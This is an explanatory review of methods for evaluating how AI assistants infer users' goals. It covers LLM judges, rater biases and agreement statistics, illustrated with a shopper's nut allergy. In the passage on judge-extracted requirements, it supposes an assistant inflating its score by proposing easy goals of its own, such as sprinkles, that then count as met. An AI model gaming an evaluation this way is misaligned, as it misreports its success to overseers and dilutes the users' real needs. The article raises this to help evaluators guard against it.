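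With little extra work, an evaluator could have a judge re-examine every reported breach after the conversation ends, using the full transcript. If this second reading eliminated four in five false alarms, the 26% would fall to about 5%.

### Goals that nobody has written down

UGST needs the complete goal in advance. An assistant helping Zoe doesn't have it, so GOOD, the system built by Ma and colleagues, has to infer her goals as she talks. It keeps several candidate lists of goals, each with up to eight entries. A language model proposes new lists from the conversation and picks out unsuitable ones for removal. A placeholder list for "something else" always stays, so the system can choose it when none of the other lists fits.

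The more elaborate of GOOD's two versions ranks the lists by tournament. It shows a model two lists and the transcript, and asks which list better represents what the user wants. The winner gets two win points and the loser two loss points. If the model finds both equally likely, each list gets one win point, and if it finds both equally unlikely, each gets one loss point. For a list with $w$ win points and $l$ loss points, GOOD then calculates

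$$\alpha = w + 1, \quad \beta = l + 1, \quad \text{mean} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \quad \text{variance} = \frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}.$$

These are the mean and variance of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. GOOD treats a list as certain enough to act on when its mean is at least 0.85 and its variance is at most 0.02. A list with two outright wins and no losses has a mean of 5/6, or 0.83, which is too low. A third outright win raises the mean to 0.875, with a variance of 0.012, so the list qualifies. A list with one outright loss needs eight outright wins to reach a mean of 0.85.

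To save money, GOOD compares only 30% of the possible pairs. Ten lists make 45 pairs, so the model compares 13 or 14 of them, and each list is in between two and three comparisons on average. Which lists qualify therefore depends partly on chance. The qualifying lists go to a planner, which searches the shop and fills the cart. The planner also receives the other lists, as things it might ask the user about. In the simpler version of GOOD, a model just picks the most likely list.

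The mean measures how well a list does against the other lists, but it is easy to misread as the probability that the list is right. Tournament scores don't have to add up to 1, unlike the probabilities of competing goals under Bayes' rule, so two similar lists for a lemon cake can both reach 0.875. A poor list can also reach that score by beating worse ones.

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. In one test, the candidates were four rewordings of each of the five answers. Pairwise comparison put a correct answer first every time, while asking a model directly for the most likely candidate did so 59% or 63% of the time, depending on the model. In the other test, a model wrote its own candidates, which might not include the right answer. Pairwise comparison scored 33%, about the same as every other method.

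There were only 30 of these questions, and none were about users' goals. But the result fits the earlier case in which no candidate goal mentioned Zoe's allergy. To find out why a tracker failed, an evaluator should check whether the right goal was ever among the candidates before looking at how the tracker ranked it.

### The cart and the reasoning behind it

Ma and colleagues score the finished cart with a separate checklist for each shopper. In the earlier example, a cart that is perfect apart from a bag of almonds scores 8 out of 10 on Zoe's checklist. Adding hazelnuts and peanuts lowers the score by only another 0.9 points, to about 7. A safe cart with half the essential ingredients, some salt and some berries scores $2 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 8$, the same as the cart with the almonds. Nuts are on the same forbidden list as very sugary or artificial ingredients, so the almonds lower the score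 no more than an artificial flavouring would.

Some items on the checklists have no basis in the shopper's profile. Lena, another simulated shopper, has no allergies and loves experimenting with unusual flavours. Her checklist still forbids peanuts and hazelnuts, so her assistant loses 2.1 points for adding a bag of hazelnuts, although Lena could not have given it a reason to avoid them. Setting a low maximum score for any cart with an allergen would fix Zoe's checklist, but someone needs to compare Lena's with her profile before scoring starts.

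On these task scores, at least one configuration of GOOD roughly matched or beat the baselines in every domain. But Ma and colleagues ran seven configurations of GOOD and only one of each baseline. If the seven differed only by chance, the best would score about 1.35 standard deviations above their average, so part of any advantage may come from having more attempts.

Two further scores concern the goals themselves. For the goal-update score, a judge rates from 0 to 10 how well the conversation justifies the goals added and removed in each round. For the interpretability score, the judge rates how clearly each action follows from the goals the system had at the time.

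Neither baseline keeps a list of goals. One reads the full conversation before acting, and the other reads a summary. Ma and colleagues tell the judge to treat the absence of visible goal reasoning as a failure, and acknowledge that they expected the resulting gap "by design". They still take the gap as confirmation that an explicit goal list is what makes behaviour interpretable. The comparison can't support this, because a baseline would score badly however sensible its actions were. Even a summary that read "wants a lemon cake, allergic to nuts" would count as no goal tracking.

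A fairer comparison would have every system write down its current goals after each round and score them all the same way. An evaluator could also show the judge GOOD's actions for Zoe beside the goal lists from another shopper's conversation. If the interpretability score stayed high, the judge would be rewarding the presence of a list regardless of its contents. GOOD's planner also reads the transcript, so a good action may not depend on the goal list. An evaluator could test this by deleting an entry from the list and checking whether the action changes.

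The goal-update score can also miss omissions, because the question covers only additions and removals. If Zoe mentions her allergy and the assistant records nothing, the judge has no update to criticize, although a careful judge might still lower the score. Because one score covers a conversation of up to 30 rounds, dropping the allergy from the record for a single round may barely affect it.

Ma and colleagues do not report having humans check either score. Their comparison with human raters covered conversations, robot actions and carts. For carts, it used a general rating from 0 to 10 instead of the checklists.

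### When one bad turn fails the goal

Ordinary users come with no profile or list of goals, so a judge has to find the goals in the transcript. In *Mind the Goal*, Piskala, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for AIDA, a workplace chatbot that answers employees' questions on topics such as leave, expenses and IT. Their judges decide whether each turn in a conversation starts a new goal or continues the last one, and mark the turn as a success or a failure. A goal succeeds only if all its turns do, and the goal success rate is the share of goals that succeed.

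This rule is deliberately strict. If an employee gets the right answer after rephrasing a question, the goal still fails, because the employee shouldn't have had to ask twice. Similarly, an assistant that forgets Zoe's allergy and accounts for it only after she complains has failed, even if the final cart is perfect. The strictness is useful for measuring how well an assistant tracks goals.

But the rule also makes longer goals fail more often, even when their turns are no harder. If each turn succeeds independently with probability $p$, a goal with $n$ turns succeeds with probability $p^n$. In a sample of 1,915 goals, AIDA succeeded at 78%, but at only 66% of those with two or more turns. Piskala and colleagues take this as a sign that complex conversations are riskier. They may be, but if every turn succeeded 81% of the time, two-turn goals would also succeed 66% of the time. Publishing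 the success rate per turn would show how much of the drop comes from harder turns.

Three models label each conversation, and the majority label is used. A person steps in only when all three disagree. This can happen when the models label the cause of a failure, which has seven options, but not when they judge whether a turn starts a new goal or whether the assistant succeeded, because those are yes-or-no questions. A two-to-one vote on whether the assistant succeeded therefore gets no human review, although review would probably help most in those cases.

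Human reviewers agreed with the models' labels in about 75% of cases. This measure is strict, because a single disagreement about the division into goals, the quality of a turn or the cause of a failure made the whole case count as a disagreement. Only the division into goals and the quality of turns affect the goal success rate, and reviewers disagreed with the models about at least one of these in 13% of conversations. Piskala and colleagues don't report how many conversations the reviewers read, or how the 13% divides between the two.

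The results on causes of failure need extra caution because the paper defines code E4 in two ways. In its list of causes, E4 means that the chatbot failed to retrieve any relevant information, but in the prompt printed in the appendix, E4 means that the chatbot misunderstood the question. In the results, E4 is labeled as retrieval failure and is the most common cause, at 38% of failed goals. If the team used the prompt as printed and then read the codes from the list, the most common cause was actually misunderstanding, which matters most for goal inference.

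### When only the end counts

Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, take the opposite approach and score where the conversation ends up. Their assistants handle shopping and payment accounts. The usual way to test such an assistant is to build a working imitation of the shop and check its database afterwards, which is slow. AppWorld, a well-known test of this kind, took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code to build.

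Chuang and colleagues replace the database with a language model that keeps a "proxy state", a record of what the database would contain, such as an account balance. Each of their 208 scenarios sets out the user's goal, the starting facts, and the expected final record and behaviour. After the conversation, a judge compares the outcome with these expectations. An assistant that put almond flour in the cart and removed it after a complaint could pass this test, though it would fail the one used for AIDA.

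They also avoid the build-up of errors that affects UGST. At each step, the tracker rebuilds the record from everything that has happened so far instead of editing the previous version. Suppose a tracker has an 8% chance of making a mistake at each step. After ten steps, only 43% of its records would be correct if it carried its mistakes forward, compared with 92% if it rebuilt the record each time. Rebuilding takes more computation as a conversation grows, and it doesn't help when the tracker misreads the same passage every time.

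Chuang and colleagues report that agreement between the judge and humans exceeds 90%. Two experts labelled 50 conversations, and the paper says that both experts and the judge agreed on 82.7% of them for goal completion and 94.7% for each of two checks on whether the simulated user or tools had made things up. The average of the three is 90.7%, which is presumably the basis for the claim of over 90%. But 82.7% isn't a possible share of 50 conversations, since 41 would be 82% and 42 would be 84%.

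The likeliest explanation is that the researchers averaged over pairs of raters. Three raters make three pairs, so 50 conversations give 150 pairs, and 124 out of 150 is 82.7%. With a yes-or-no label, a unanimous conversation contributes three agreeing pairs, and a conversation with one dissenter contributes one. If $x$ is the number of unanimous conversations, then

$$3x + (50 - x) = 124, \qquad x = 37.$$

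On this reading, all three agreed on 37 of the 50 conversations, or 74%. The judge's average agreement with the two experts would be between 74%, if the judge was always the dissenter, and 87%, if it never was. By the same calculation, 94.7% corresponds to 46 unanimous conversations, or 92%.

This benchmark is a weaker test of goal inference than the name of its main score, goal completion, might suggest. The standard simulated user gives complete instructions at the start, so the assistant mostly has to carry them out. Even so, performance falls in longer conversations. Qwen3 30B completed 75% of the goals in conversations of one or two turns and 43% in those of five or more. This drop can't come from a rule that fails a goal for any bad turn, because the benchmark scores only the outcome. Some of the conversations may have been long because the assistant was already struggling.

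### Where one goal ends and the next begins

Suppose only the fourth turn of a six-turn conversation fails. Under the rule that Piskala and colleagues use, the success rate is 0% if the whole conversation is one goal, 50% if it is two goals of three turns each, and 83% if every turn is its own goal. Judges who agree about every turn can therefore give different scores if they divide the conversation into goals differently.

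Their method also requires each goal to occupy a continuous stretch of conversation. If Zoe asks about the cake, then about Sunday delivery, then about the cake again, the judge has to count the cake as two goals or assign her last question to the delivery goal. Piskala and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest representing goals as a network instead of a sequence in future work.

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on how far judges agree about the division. Its system, CoTrace, traces whether the person or the chatbot shaped each goal in a conversation. It represents a goal as a desired outcome with a set of requirements that a reviewer could mark as met or unmet. The judge can create, revise or delete requirements as the conversation goes on, so it could record Zoe dropping the frosting as a change of goal. Of the methods compared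 here, CoTrace handles a real change of mind most naturally.

Kim and colleagues gave several judge models the same list of small actions from each conversation, such as asking a question or setting a limit. Each model then worked out which actions belonged to which outcomes and requirements. To compare two models, the researchers paired up their most similar goals and measured the overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which for sets of actions $A$ and $B$ is

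$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If one judge links "no nuts" to two of Zoe's actions and another links it to those two and two others, the similarity is 2/4, or 50%. The table shows each model's average overlap with GPT-5.2, the default judge.

| Judge | Outcomes | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.4% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.2% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | 28.0% |

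Kim and colleagues call this a strict measure because small differences in how finely a judge divides the conversation lower the score. But it is lenient in another way, because the average covers only matched goals. Llama 3.1 8B produced about 2.7 times as many requirements as GPT-5.2, so most of its requirements can't have been matched.

Newer judges may well agree more closely than these did, but better models can't remove all disagreement, because there is no single correct way to divide a request into goals. "A cake for Sunday" can reasonably be one goal or five. Judges may also have different instructions about what counts as a goal. Kim and colleagues accept a requirement only if someone stated it directly or adopted it in the conversation, while Ma and colleagues encourage GOOD to add plausible guesses. Two judges that each followed one of these rules perfectly would produce different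 lists for Zoe.

Checking the extracted goals one at a time doesn't reveal this kind of disagreement. One of the researchers checked samples from 37 conversations and found that 96.6% of the goals and 92.2% of the requirements were valid. That is good evidence that the judge rarely invents goals, but it doesn't show how many goals the judge missed. It also doesn't show whether someone else would have divided the conversation in the same way, because a list of three goals and a list of eight could both be entirely valid.

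The researchers also tested how much judging errors matter by randomly corrupting up to 30% of the labels. Their main findings held in at least 86% of the simulated trials. The corruptions included dropping requirements and crediting the wrong speaker, but none split a goal in two or merged two goals. Real judges also differ systematically. Llama 3.1 8B traced 77% of requirements to something the assistant had said, compared with 37% for GPT-5.2.

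In the chatbot conversations that Kim and colleagues analysed, the model introduced 33% of the requirements in writing tasks, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. If a judge scoring the assistant counts all of these as the user's goals, the assistant earns credit for meeting targets it set itself, and it can raise its score by proposing easy ones. Zoe's assistant could suggest sprinkles, add them to the cart and gain a completed goal. Each new suggestion would also make the nut allergy a smaller share of the total. An evaluator can limit this by counting an assistant's suggestion as a goal only after the user has accepted it.

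## What human ratings can and cannot establish

Researchers usually test an LLM judge against human ratings and count any disagreement against the judge. This is only fair if the raters were able to know the answer, which depends on who they are, what they saw and which answers they could give.

### Users, observers and experts

Suppose an assistant writes down "ingredients for a lemon drizzle cake, no nuts" as Zoe's goal, and a researcher wants a person to score it. The possible raters know different things.

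| Rater | What they know | What they can judge | What they can't judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoe | What she wanted, including what she never said | Whether the goal is right | Whether a stranger could have worked it out |
| An observer with the transcript | What Zoe and the assistant said | Whether the conversation supports the goal | Whether the goal is true of her |
| A baker or an allergy nurse | What the cake or the allergy requires | Whether the cart would meet the goal | Which cake she had in mind |

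Zoe's answer is the best evidence of whether the assistant inferred her goal correctly, as long as she has made up her mind. But she is a poor judge of the assistant's reasoning, because she can't easily set aside what she knows. A remark like "nothing risky, please" may seem to her an obvious reference to the allergy. An expert can catch problems that both Zoe and an observer might miss, such as marzipan in a box of cake decorations.

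Observers are the easiest to recruit, and their ratings depend on who they are. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, 123 people labelled the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts. Three annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race then labelled each post, and so did three who differed from the writer in at least two of these. Against the writers' labels, the similar annotators had an average $F_1$ of 0.32 and the others 0.28. LLMs scored 0.40, mainly because they found half of the emotions that the writers reported, while the similar annotators found 29% and the others 24%.

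If an LLM judge infers users' goals more accurately than the observers it is validated against, some of its correct verdicts will count as errors.

Observers may also rely too much on wording. In the customer-service chats of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), 91% of the "desire" labels came only from observers and not from the customers themselves. The researchers suggest that words such as "want" may have prompted these labels. Similarly, an observer might record speed as one of Zoe's goals because she said "I just want something quick", when she was only being polite.

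### Raters who have read the profile

Showing raters a simulated user's hidden profile helps them decide whether an inferred goal is right, but it can distort their judgment of whether the assistant had good reason to infer it.

Suppose Zoe has said only that she wants a light cake for Sunday and would like to keep it simple, and the assistant records the goal "no nuts". An observer who has only the transcript will wonder where that goal came from. A rater who has read Zoe's profile knows the goal is correct, may look back through the conversation for a clue, and can then mistake "keep it simple" for one. The assistant then gets credit for an inference that the conversation didn't support.

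An assistant that recorded "no nuts" for every shopper would get this credit whenever the shopper had an allergy. Benchmark profiles probably contain more allergies than real shoppers have, because an allergy makes a good test, so this habit could raise the assistant's average score.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) distinguishes two biases that apply here. Hindsight bias makes people who know the outcome overestimate how predictable it was, so a rater with the profile might think that Zoe's allergy was easy to guess. Outcome bias makes people think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, so the same rater might also call a reasonable purchase careless because it could have made her ill.

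Researchers can measure hindsight bias by changing only what the rater knows. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) does this with models. The model assesses other evaluators' estimate, and in one version it also learns the true value, which those evaluators didn't have. If its assessment moves towards the true value, that indicates hindsight bias.

The same approach would work for goal inference. Two groups of raters could read the same transcript and "no nuts" entry, but one group's profile would mention the allergy and the other's would not. Both groups should give the same answers on average when asked whether the conversation justified the entry.

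Hiding the profile from everyone would be a mistake, though. In *Graders should cheat* (2025), both human and LLM graders did better when they had extra information such as a reference answer and a rating guideline. Those graders were judging whether an answer was right, which is easier with an answer key. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes how LLM judges benefit from extra context but also become biased by it.

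To avoid hindsight bias, raters can first judge from the transcript whether the inference was justified, submit that answer, and only then open the profile to judge whether the goal was correct. The analysts in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed a similar order for the same reason, assessing the chatbot's answers themselves before interpreting other evaluators' feedback.

### Two meanings of a successful conversation

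Users and observers may also be judging different things when they call a conversation successful. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) tested the same LLM judges against both users' and observers' ratings.

The users' ratings come from CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 recorded conversations between strangers, who talked for at least 25 minutes and then filled in a survey. The researchers combined the answers about enjoyment, quality and similar matters into a success score from 0 to 1. Four models rated the conversations from 0 to 10, using the audio or the transcript. The highest rank correlation between a model's ratings and the participants' scores was 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

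The judge with that correlation looked much better on an easier test, which paired conversations from the most and least successful groups. Its ratings identified the more successful conversation 93.6% of the time, but always choosing the longer one was right 83.2% of the time. These two groups also contain only 126 of the 1,636 conversations that had a success score. On pairs drawn from the whole range, the best judge was right 66.4% of the time, compared with 61.3% for choosing the longer conversation.

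CANDOR's participants had no task to complete, so their scores reflect how they felt about a chat. Züfle and colleagues created the Voice Arena Goal Dataset to test conversations with a task, in which callers book a flight for two people or change one passenger's booking. Each of the 40 versions of these tasks has five recordings, one with a human agent and four with different AI systems. Outside raters, averaging about four per task, compared the recordings in pairs and chose the agent that handled the task better.

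A human rater agreed with the other raters 84.2% of the time. The best LLM judge agreed with the raters' majority 64.7% of the time, slightly less than the 65.0% achieved by always choosing the shorter call. One judge agreed with the majority only 38.4% of the time, which is worse than chance. These figures exclude about a third of the pairs, on which the raters' votes were tied. The judges were fairly small open models, so the best current models may do much better.

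The two length baselines predict ratings in opposite directions, because strangers who enjoy a chat keep talking, while a long booking call suggests that something went wrong. A judge that applies one general standard of good conversation would therefore struggle to match both sets of ratings. Neither set directly measures goal inference. People can enjoy talking to someone who misunderstands them, and an agent can complete a booking because the caller stated every detail.

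Züfle and colleagues also found a way to put different judges on the same scale. If a judge's ratings have mean $\mu_m$ and standard deviation $\sigma_m$, and the human scores have mean $\mu_h$ and standard deviation $\sigma_h$, a rating $c$ becomes

$$t(c) = \mu_h + \frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_m}(c - \mu_m).$$

They recommend estimating these values from a fixed set of 32 CANDOR conversations. The adjustment makes ratings from different judges easier to compare, and it carried over to the booking calls. But it doesn't change how each judge ranks the conversations, so a judge that rated the worse agent higher still does, even though its scores now have the same average and spread as human scores.

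### When raters can see the verdict

Sometimes people see a judge's verdict before giving their own, as in the user study of *OnGoal*, the tool that tracks a writer's goals in a chat. GPT-4o runs all three stages of the tracking, separately from the chatbot.

In the infer stage, the model reads each user message and lists any questions, requests, offers or suggestions as goals. In the merge stage, it compares them with the existing list, combines similar goals, replaces those that a new goal contradicts and keeps the rest. In the evaluate stage, it checks the chatbot's reply against each goal and marks it as confirmed, contradicted or ignored. The user sees the verdict as a coloured symbol under the reply and can open an explanation that cites phrases from the reply as evidence.

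In the study, twenty people, mostly students, each had 15 minutes to write a five-paragraph article with a chatbot for two fictional bosses with conflicting demands. One wanted conversational language, storytelling and rich metaphors, while the other wanted formal language, research and plain facts. Ten participants used the full tool, and ten used an ordinary chat window that listed the same goals but showed no verdicts. After each reply, they rated from 1 to 5 whether it satisfied one of the six goals, chosen at random, and how confident they were.

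Participants who had the full tool rated the infer stage 4.1 out of 5 for accuracy, the merge stage 4.0 and the evaluate stage only 2.9. The lower score for evaluation makes sense because people know what they asked for but can easily disagree about whether an article is formal enough. The 4.1 is weak evidence that the tool infers goals well, because nobody checked the infer stage's output against expert labels. The researchers had also entered the bosses' six goals in advance, so this stage only had to pick up whatever else people typed.

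The participants who could see the system's verdicts agreed with them more often than those who couldn't. One explanation is anchoring, which *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) describes as relying on a single piece of information to make a decision. The other is that people noticed something in the system's evidence that they had missed and corrected their answers. One participant changed a "no" to a "yes" after reading the system's examples and said they had changed their mind.

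That participant's account is good evidence that some corrections were real, but the ratings as a whole suggest that anchoring also played a part. By the system's own count, the chatbot satisfied about as many goals with the full tool (3.7) as without it (3.8). Yet participants with the full tool rated goal satisfaction 4.5 on average, compared with 4.1 in the other group, so the verdicts seem to have changed the ratings more than they changed the articles.

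The evidence wasn't always convincing. One participant noticed that the system used some of the same evidence to show both that a goal was satisfied and that it was ignored. Another spent a lot of effort going against the system's verdicts. Participants who could see the verdicts averaged 4.7 in confidence when they agreed with the system and 3.5 when they disagreed, while those who couldn't see them averaged 4.2 in both cases.

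The study had ten people per group, which is too few to determine how much each explanation contributed. A larger study could include some deliberately wrong verdicts. If the evidence corrects people, they should follow the right verdicts and resist the wrong ones, whereas anchoring would pull them towards both.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied a similar effect with 410 annotators, who labelled the themes in excerpts from community discussions. Some groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but most of these groups reported more confidence in their answers. They also adopted many suggestions, which changed the overall distribution of labels. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because annotators with suggestions failed simple comprehension checks about as often as those without.

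When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels to score the LLM that had suggested them, its measured performance rose significantly. The assisted labels weren't necessarily worse, since many excerpts had several plausible themes. But they were no longer an independent test. Suppose a judge agrees with unassisted raters on a share $a$ of cases. If seeing the verdict makes raters switch to it in a share $s$ of the remaining cases, and nobody switches away from it, agreement becomes

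$$a + (1-a)s.$$

With $a = 0.70$ and $s = 1/3$, agreement rises from 70% to 80% even though the judge hasn't changed. Even if every switch corrected a real mistake, the 80% wouldn't measure how often the judge agrees with people who haven't seen its verdict.

### When more than one answer is acceptable

Raters who work independently can still give misleading answers if the form lets them choose only one option. In the WAGIBench recording of someone drawing a vase, every human rater chose drawing tutorials over the reference goal of searching for images. Some of them may have thought that both would help, but they could not record that.

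*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where a single rater could reasonably give more than one rating. It compares the usual forced choice with a "response set", in which the rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply.

Suppose ten observers have to say whether Zoe's request for "something citrusy" supports lemon drizzle as her goal. Four say yes and six say no, but three of those six think that yes would also be reasonable. Let $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ be the shares that chose each answer, and let $\beta$ be the share of the "no" group who would also accept "yes". Then the share of observers who accept "yes" is

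$$p_{\text{yes}} + \beta\,p_{\text{no}} = 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7.$$

A majority vote rejects the inference, although 70% of the observers find it acceptable. A judge that answers "yes" is therefore wrong if the standard is the majority vote, but right if the standard is what most observers find acceptable. We can't determine $\beta$ from the votes alone, so a four-to-six split is compatible with any acceptance rate from 40% to 100%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that this information can't be recovered from forced choices unless the task specifies what raters should do when more than one answer fits.

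They then tested eight commercial LLMs as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Each judge answered repeatedly in both formats, and the judges differed widely in how they made forced choices. On a task about the fluency of summaries, estimates of $\beta$ for three judges ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53. The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated human response sets using different values of $\beta$ from the range they had found for the judges.

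Whether human raters gave forced-choice or response-set ratings could change which judge looked best. On the toxicity task, Mistral Small ranked seventh of eight judges by the forced-choice standard but first by the response-set standard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by the forced-choice standard, but by the response-set standard its decisions about which comments were toxic were 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small's. On the fluency task, choosing a judge by one of the forced-choice measures added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

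These results show how much the choice of format can matter, but not how often it does in practice. The simulated human answers depend on the assumed $\beta$, which is the same for every item in a task, but real raters may find some items much more ambiguous than others. The models are also old, but better judges wouldn't solve the problem, because the lost information is about what the human raters thought.

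The easiest remedy is to specify the task fully. For goal inference, the instructions could tell raters to answer "yes" if a reasonable person who said this might have had that goal. Where the task can't be fully specified, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets. Researchers who already have forced-choice labels can collect both forced-choice answers and response sets for a small sample. In the simulations, 100 such items were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

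Response sets need careful scoring, because a judge that accepts everything will always overlap with the human answers. Guerdan and colleagues prefer a measure that compares how often people and the judge accept each answer. In Zoe's case, a judge that accepted lemon drizzle every time would differ from the human rate of 0.7 by 0.3.

### When people listen and the judge reads

Raters and the judge can also have different evidence if the raters hear a conversation and the judge reads a transcript. If Zoe sighs and says "fine, whatever's easiest", a rater who hears the sigh may conclude that she has given up on the frosting, while a judge that has only her words might record a preference for easy recipes.

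In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. They had pairs of these models talk for a minute in assigned roles, such as doctor and patient. The models produce text as they speak, and Claude Opus 5 judged from that text whether each model had stayed in its role.

Five human experts answered the same question for 140 performances in 100 conversations, using the role descriptions, the audio and speech-recognition subtitles. The judge agreed with the majority of the experts on 89.3% of the performances, while the experts agreed with one another on 77% to 88%. This comparison slightly favours the judge, because the majority view of five experts is more stable than the view of one.

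In about 5% of sessions with one model, Raon-SpeechChat, the text was a coherent conversation but the speech was fluent-sounding nonsense about something else. A judge reading the text could conclude that the model was a convincing doctor, even though its conversation partner had heard gibberish. The researchers used speech recognition to find these sessions and recorded them again.

The sample that the experts rated still contained 11 mismatches, and the judge agreed with the experts on 10 of them. This is reassuring, but with so few cases the true agreement rate could be from about 59% to almost 100%. If some of the experts had worked only from the judge's text, the researchers could have distinguished differences in judgment from differences in evidence.

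### Testing whether inferred intent helps

Giving raters better evidence doesn't help much if they answer a different question from the judge. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *AURA*, a simulated-town assistant that tries to infer what a person wants beyond their literal question. Someone who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may also want to know whether she is free to talk. AURA estimates, from 0 to 1, the gap between the literal question and the likely need. The larger the gap, the more hidden facts it may look up, such as Lin Wei's mood or availability.

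On 100 questions, an LLM judge gave AURA 0.804 for addressing the user's unstated need, compared with 0.733 for an otherwise similar assistant without intent inference. GPT-4o mini was both the judge and the model behind the assistants, so human ratings would have been a useful check on the scores.

The researchers ran two human comparisons. In each, eight raters compared 50 pairs of answers and scored them from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The first compared AURA with a plain language model, and the raters couldn't see the true state of the simulated town. The second compared AURA with a system that could look up hidden facts but didn't infer intent, and the raters could see the true state.

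| Quality | AURA | Plain model | AURA | Without intent inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.83 | 2.25 | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| Awareness of the environment | 3.82 | 1.96 | 3.72 | 3.50 |
| Believability | 3.75 | 2.16 | 3.65 | 3.63 |
| Factual accuracy | 3.71 | 2.32 | 3.65 | 3.93 |

AURA easily beat the plain model, but this is weak evidence about intent inference because the plain model also lacked access to the town's hidden facts. The second comparison isolates intent inference much better, and it showed no significant improvement. AURA did significantly worse on factual accuracy (p = 0.008), and none of the eight raters gave it the higher average. The two comparisons can't establish whether seeing the truth changed people's minds about AURA, because the model it was compared with also changed.

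Li and colleagues argue that addressing an unstated need is different from giving a better answer overall, and they claim only that AURA does the first. AURA's answers were nearly twice as long, and raters complained about the unrequested detail. The distinction is fair, but it means the human study didn't test the judge's main finding. The raters didn't see the need the researchers had written for each question, and nobody asked them whether the answer met it. To check the judge, the researchers could have asked raters, before showing them either answer, to write down what the person might want to know, and then to mark which of those needs each answer met.

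### Collecting ratings that can test a judge

Raters should give their answers before they see the judge's score, label or explanation. If the judge's evidence might correct human mistakes, raters can look at it afterwards and give a second answer. Researchers can then use the first answers to test the judge, and the changes between the first and second answers to see how persuasive the judge is.

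Raters and the judge should also work from the same material and instructions, as they did in *MM-ToolSandBox*. If the judge needs the hidden profile, one group of raters can have it too, while another works only from the transcript. But an allergy that Zoe never mentions won't be in the transcript, so a study that claims to measure whether an assistant understood its users also needs some answers from the users themselves.

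Researchers should keep every individual rating. A majority label hides whether the vote was three to two or unanimous, and a judge that disagrees with the majority is much more likely to be wrong when the vote was unanimous. Raters' reasons are also worth keeping. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) points out that a final label doesn't show which aspects of an answer mattered most to the rater. Its researchers collect spoken explanations after the task so that explaining doesn't interfere with judging.

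In the first AURA comparison, seven of the eight raters preferred AURA overall, and one preferred the plain model. That rater explained afterwards that they had counted plausible details as errors when they couldn't verify them. Li and colleagues kept the rating in their main analysis, although dropping it would have made AURA look better. In the second comparison, where raters could check the details, AURA did significantly worse only on factual accuracy.

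## How agreement is calculated and what a high figure can hide

After people and an LLM judge have scored the same cases independently, most papers describe how well the two sets of scores match with a single number, such as 80% agreement or a correlation of 0.85. The common measures capture different aspects of agreement, so a judge can do well on one and still be a poor choice for the task.

### One hundred conversations

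Suppose a human rater and a judge each decide whether an assistant understood the user's goal in 100 conversations. These results are invented:

| | Rater passes | Rater fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| Judge fails | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which the judge and the rater give the same verdict. Here it is (67 + 13)/100, or 80%. But a judge that passed every conversation without reading it would agree with the rater 74% of the time.

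Cohen's kappa allows for this. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with $p_e$, the agreement we would expect if both sides kept their overall pass rates but gave out their verdicts at random:

$$p_e = (0.80 \times 0.74) + (0.20 \times 0.26) = 0.644$$

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.644}{1 - 0.644} \approx 0.44$$

The judge has covered 44% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. A judge that passed everything would have a kappa of 0.

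Kappa doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes. If the rater's verdicts are correct, the judge passes 67 of the 74 successes, a sensitivity of 91%, but flags only 13 of the 26 failures, a specificity of 50%. A developer who used this judge to find misunderstood users would miss half of them, and 7 of the 20 conversations it flagged would be false alarms.

The judge reports a success rate of 80%, only 6 points above the rater's 74%, because its 13 wrong passes and 7 wrong fails partly cancel out. The error would be much larger for a worse assistant. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the judge would give a score of 50% to an assistant that misunderstood everyone and 91% to a perfect one. All other assistants would score between those two figures, so a real difference of 10 points between two assistants would show up as about 4.

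Specificity is also very uncertain in a sample of 100 because it depends only on the 26 failures. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either way would take about 96 failures, which would require roughly 370 conversations at this failure rate.

### How the mix of cases changes kappa

Suppose the judge keeps exactly the same sensitivity and specificity but scores conversations that are harder or easier for the assistant.

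| Share of conversations that fail | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.41 |
| 26% | 80% | 0.44 |
| 5% | 89% | 0.25 |

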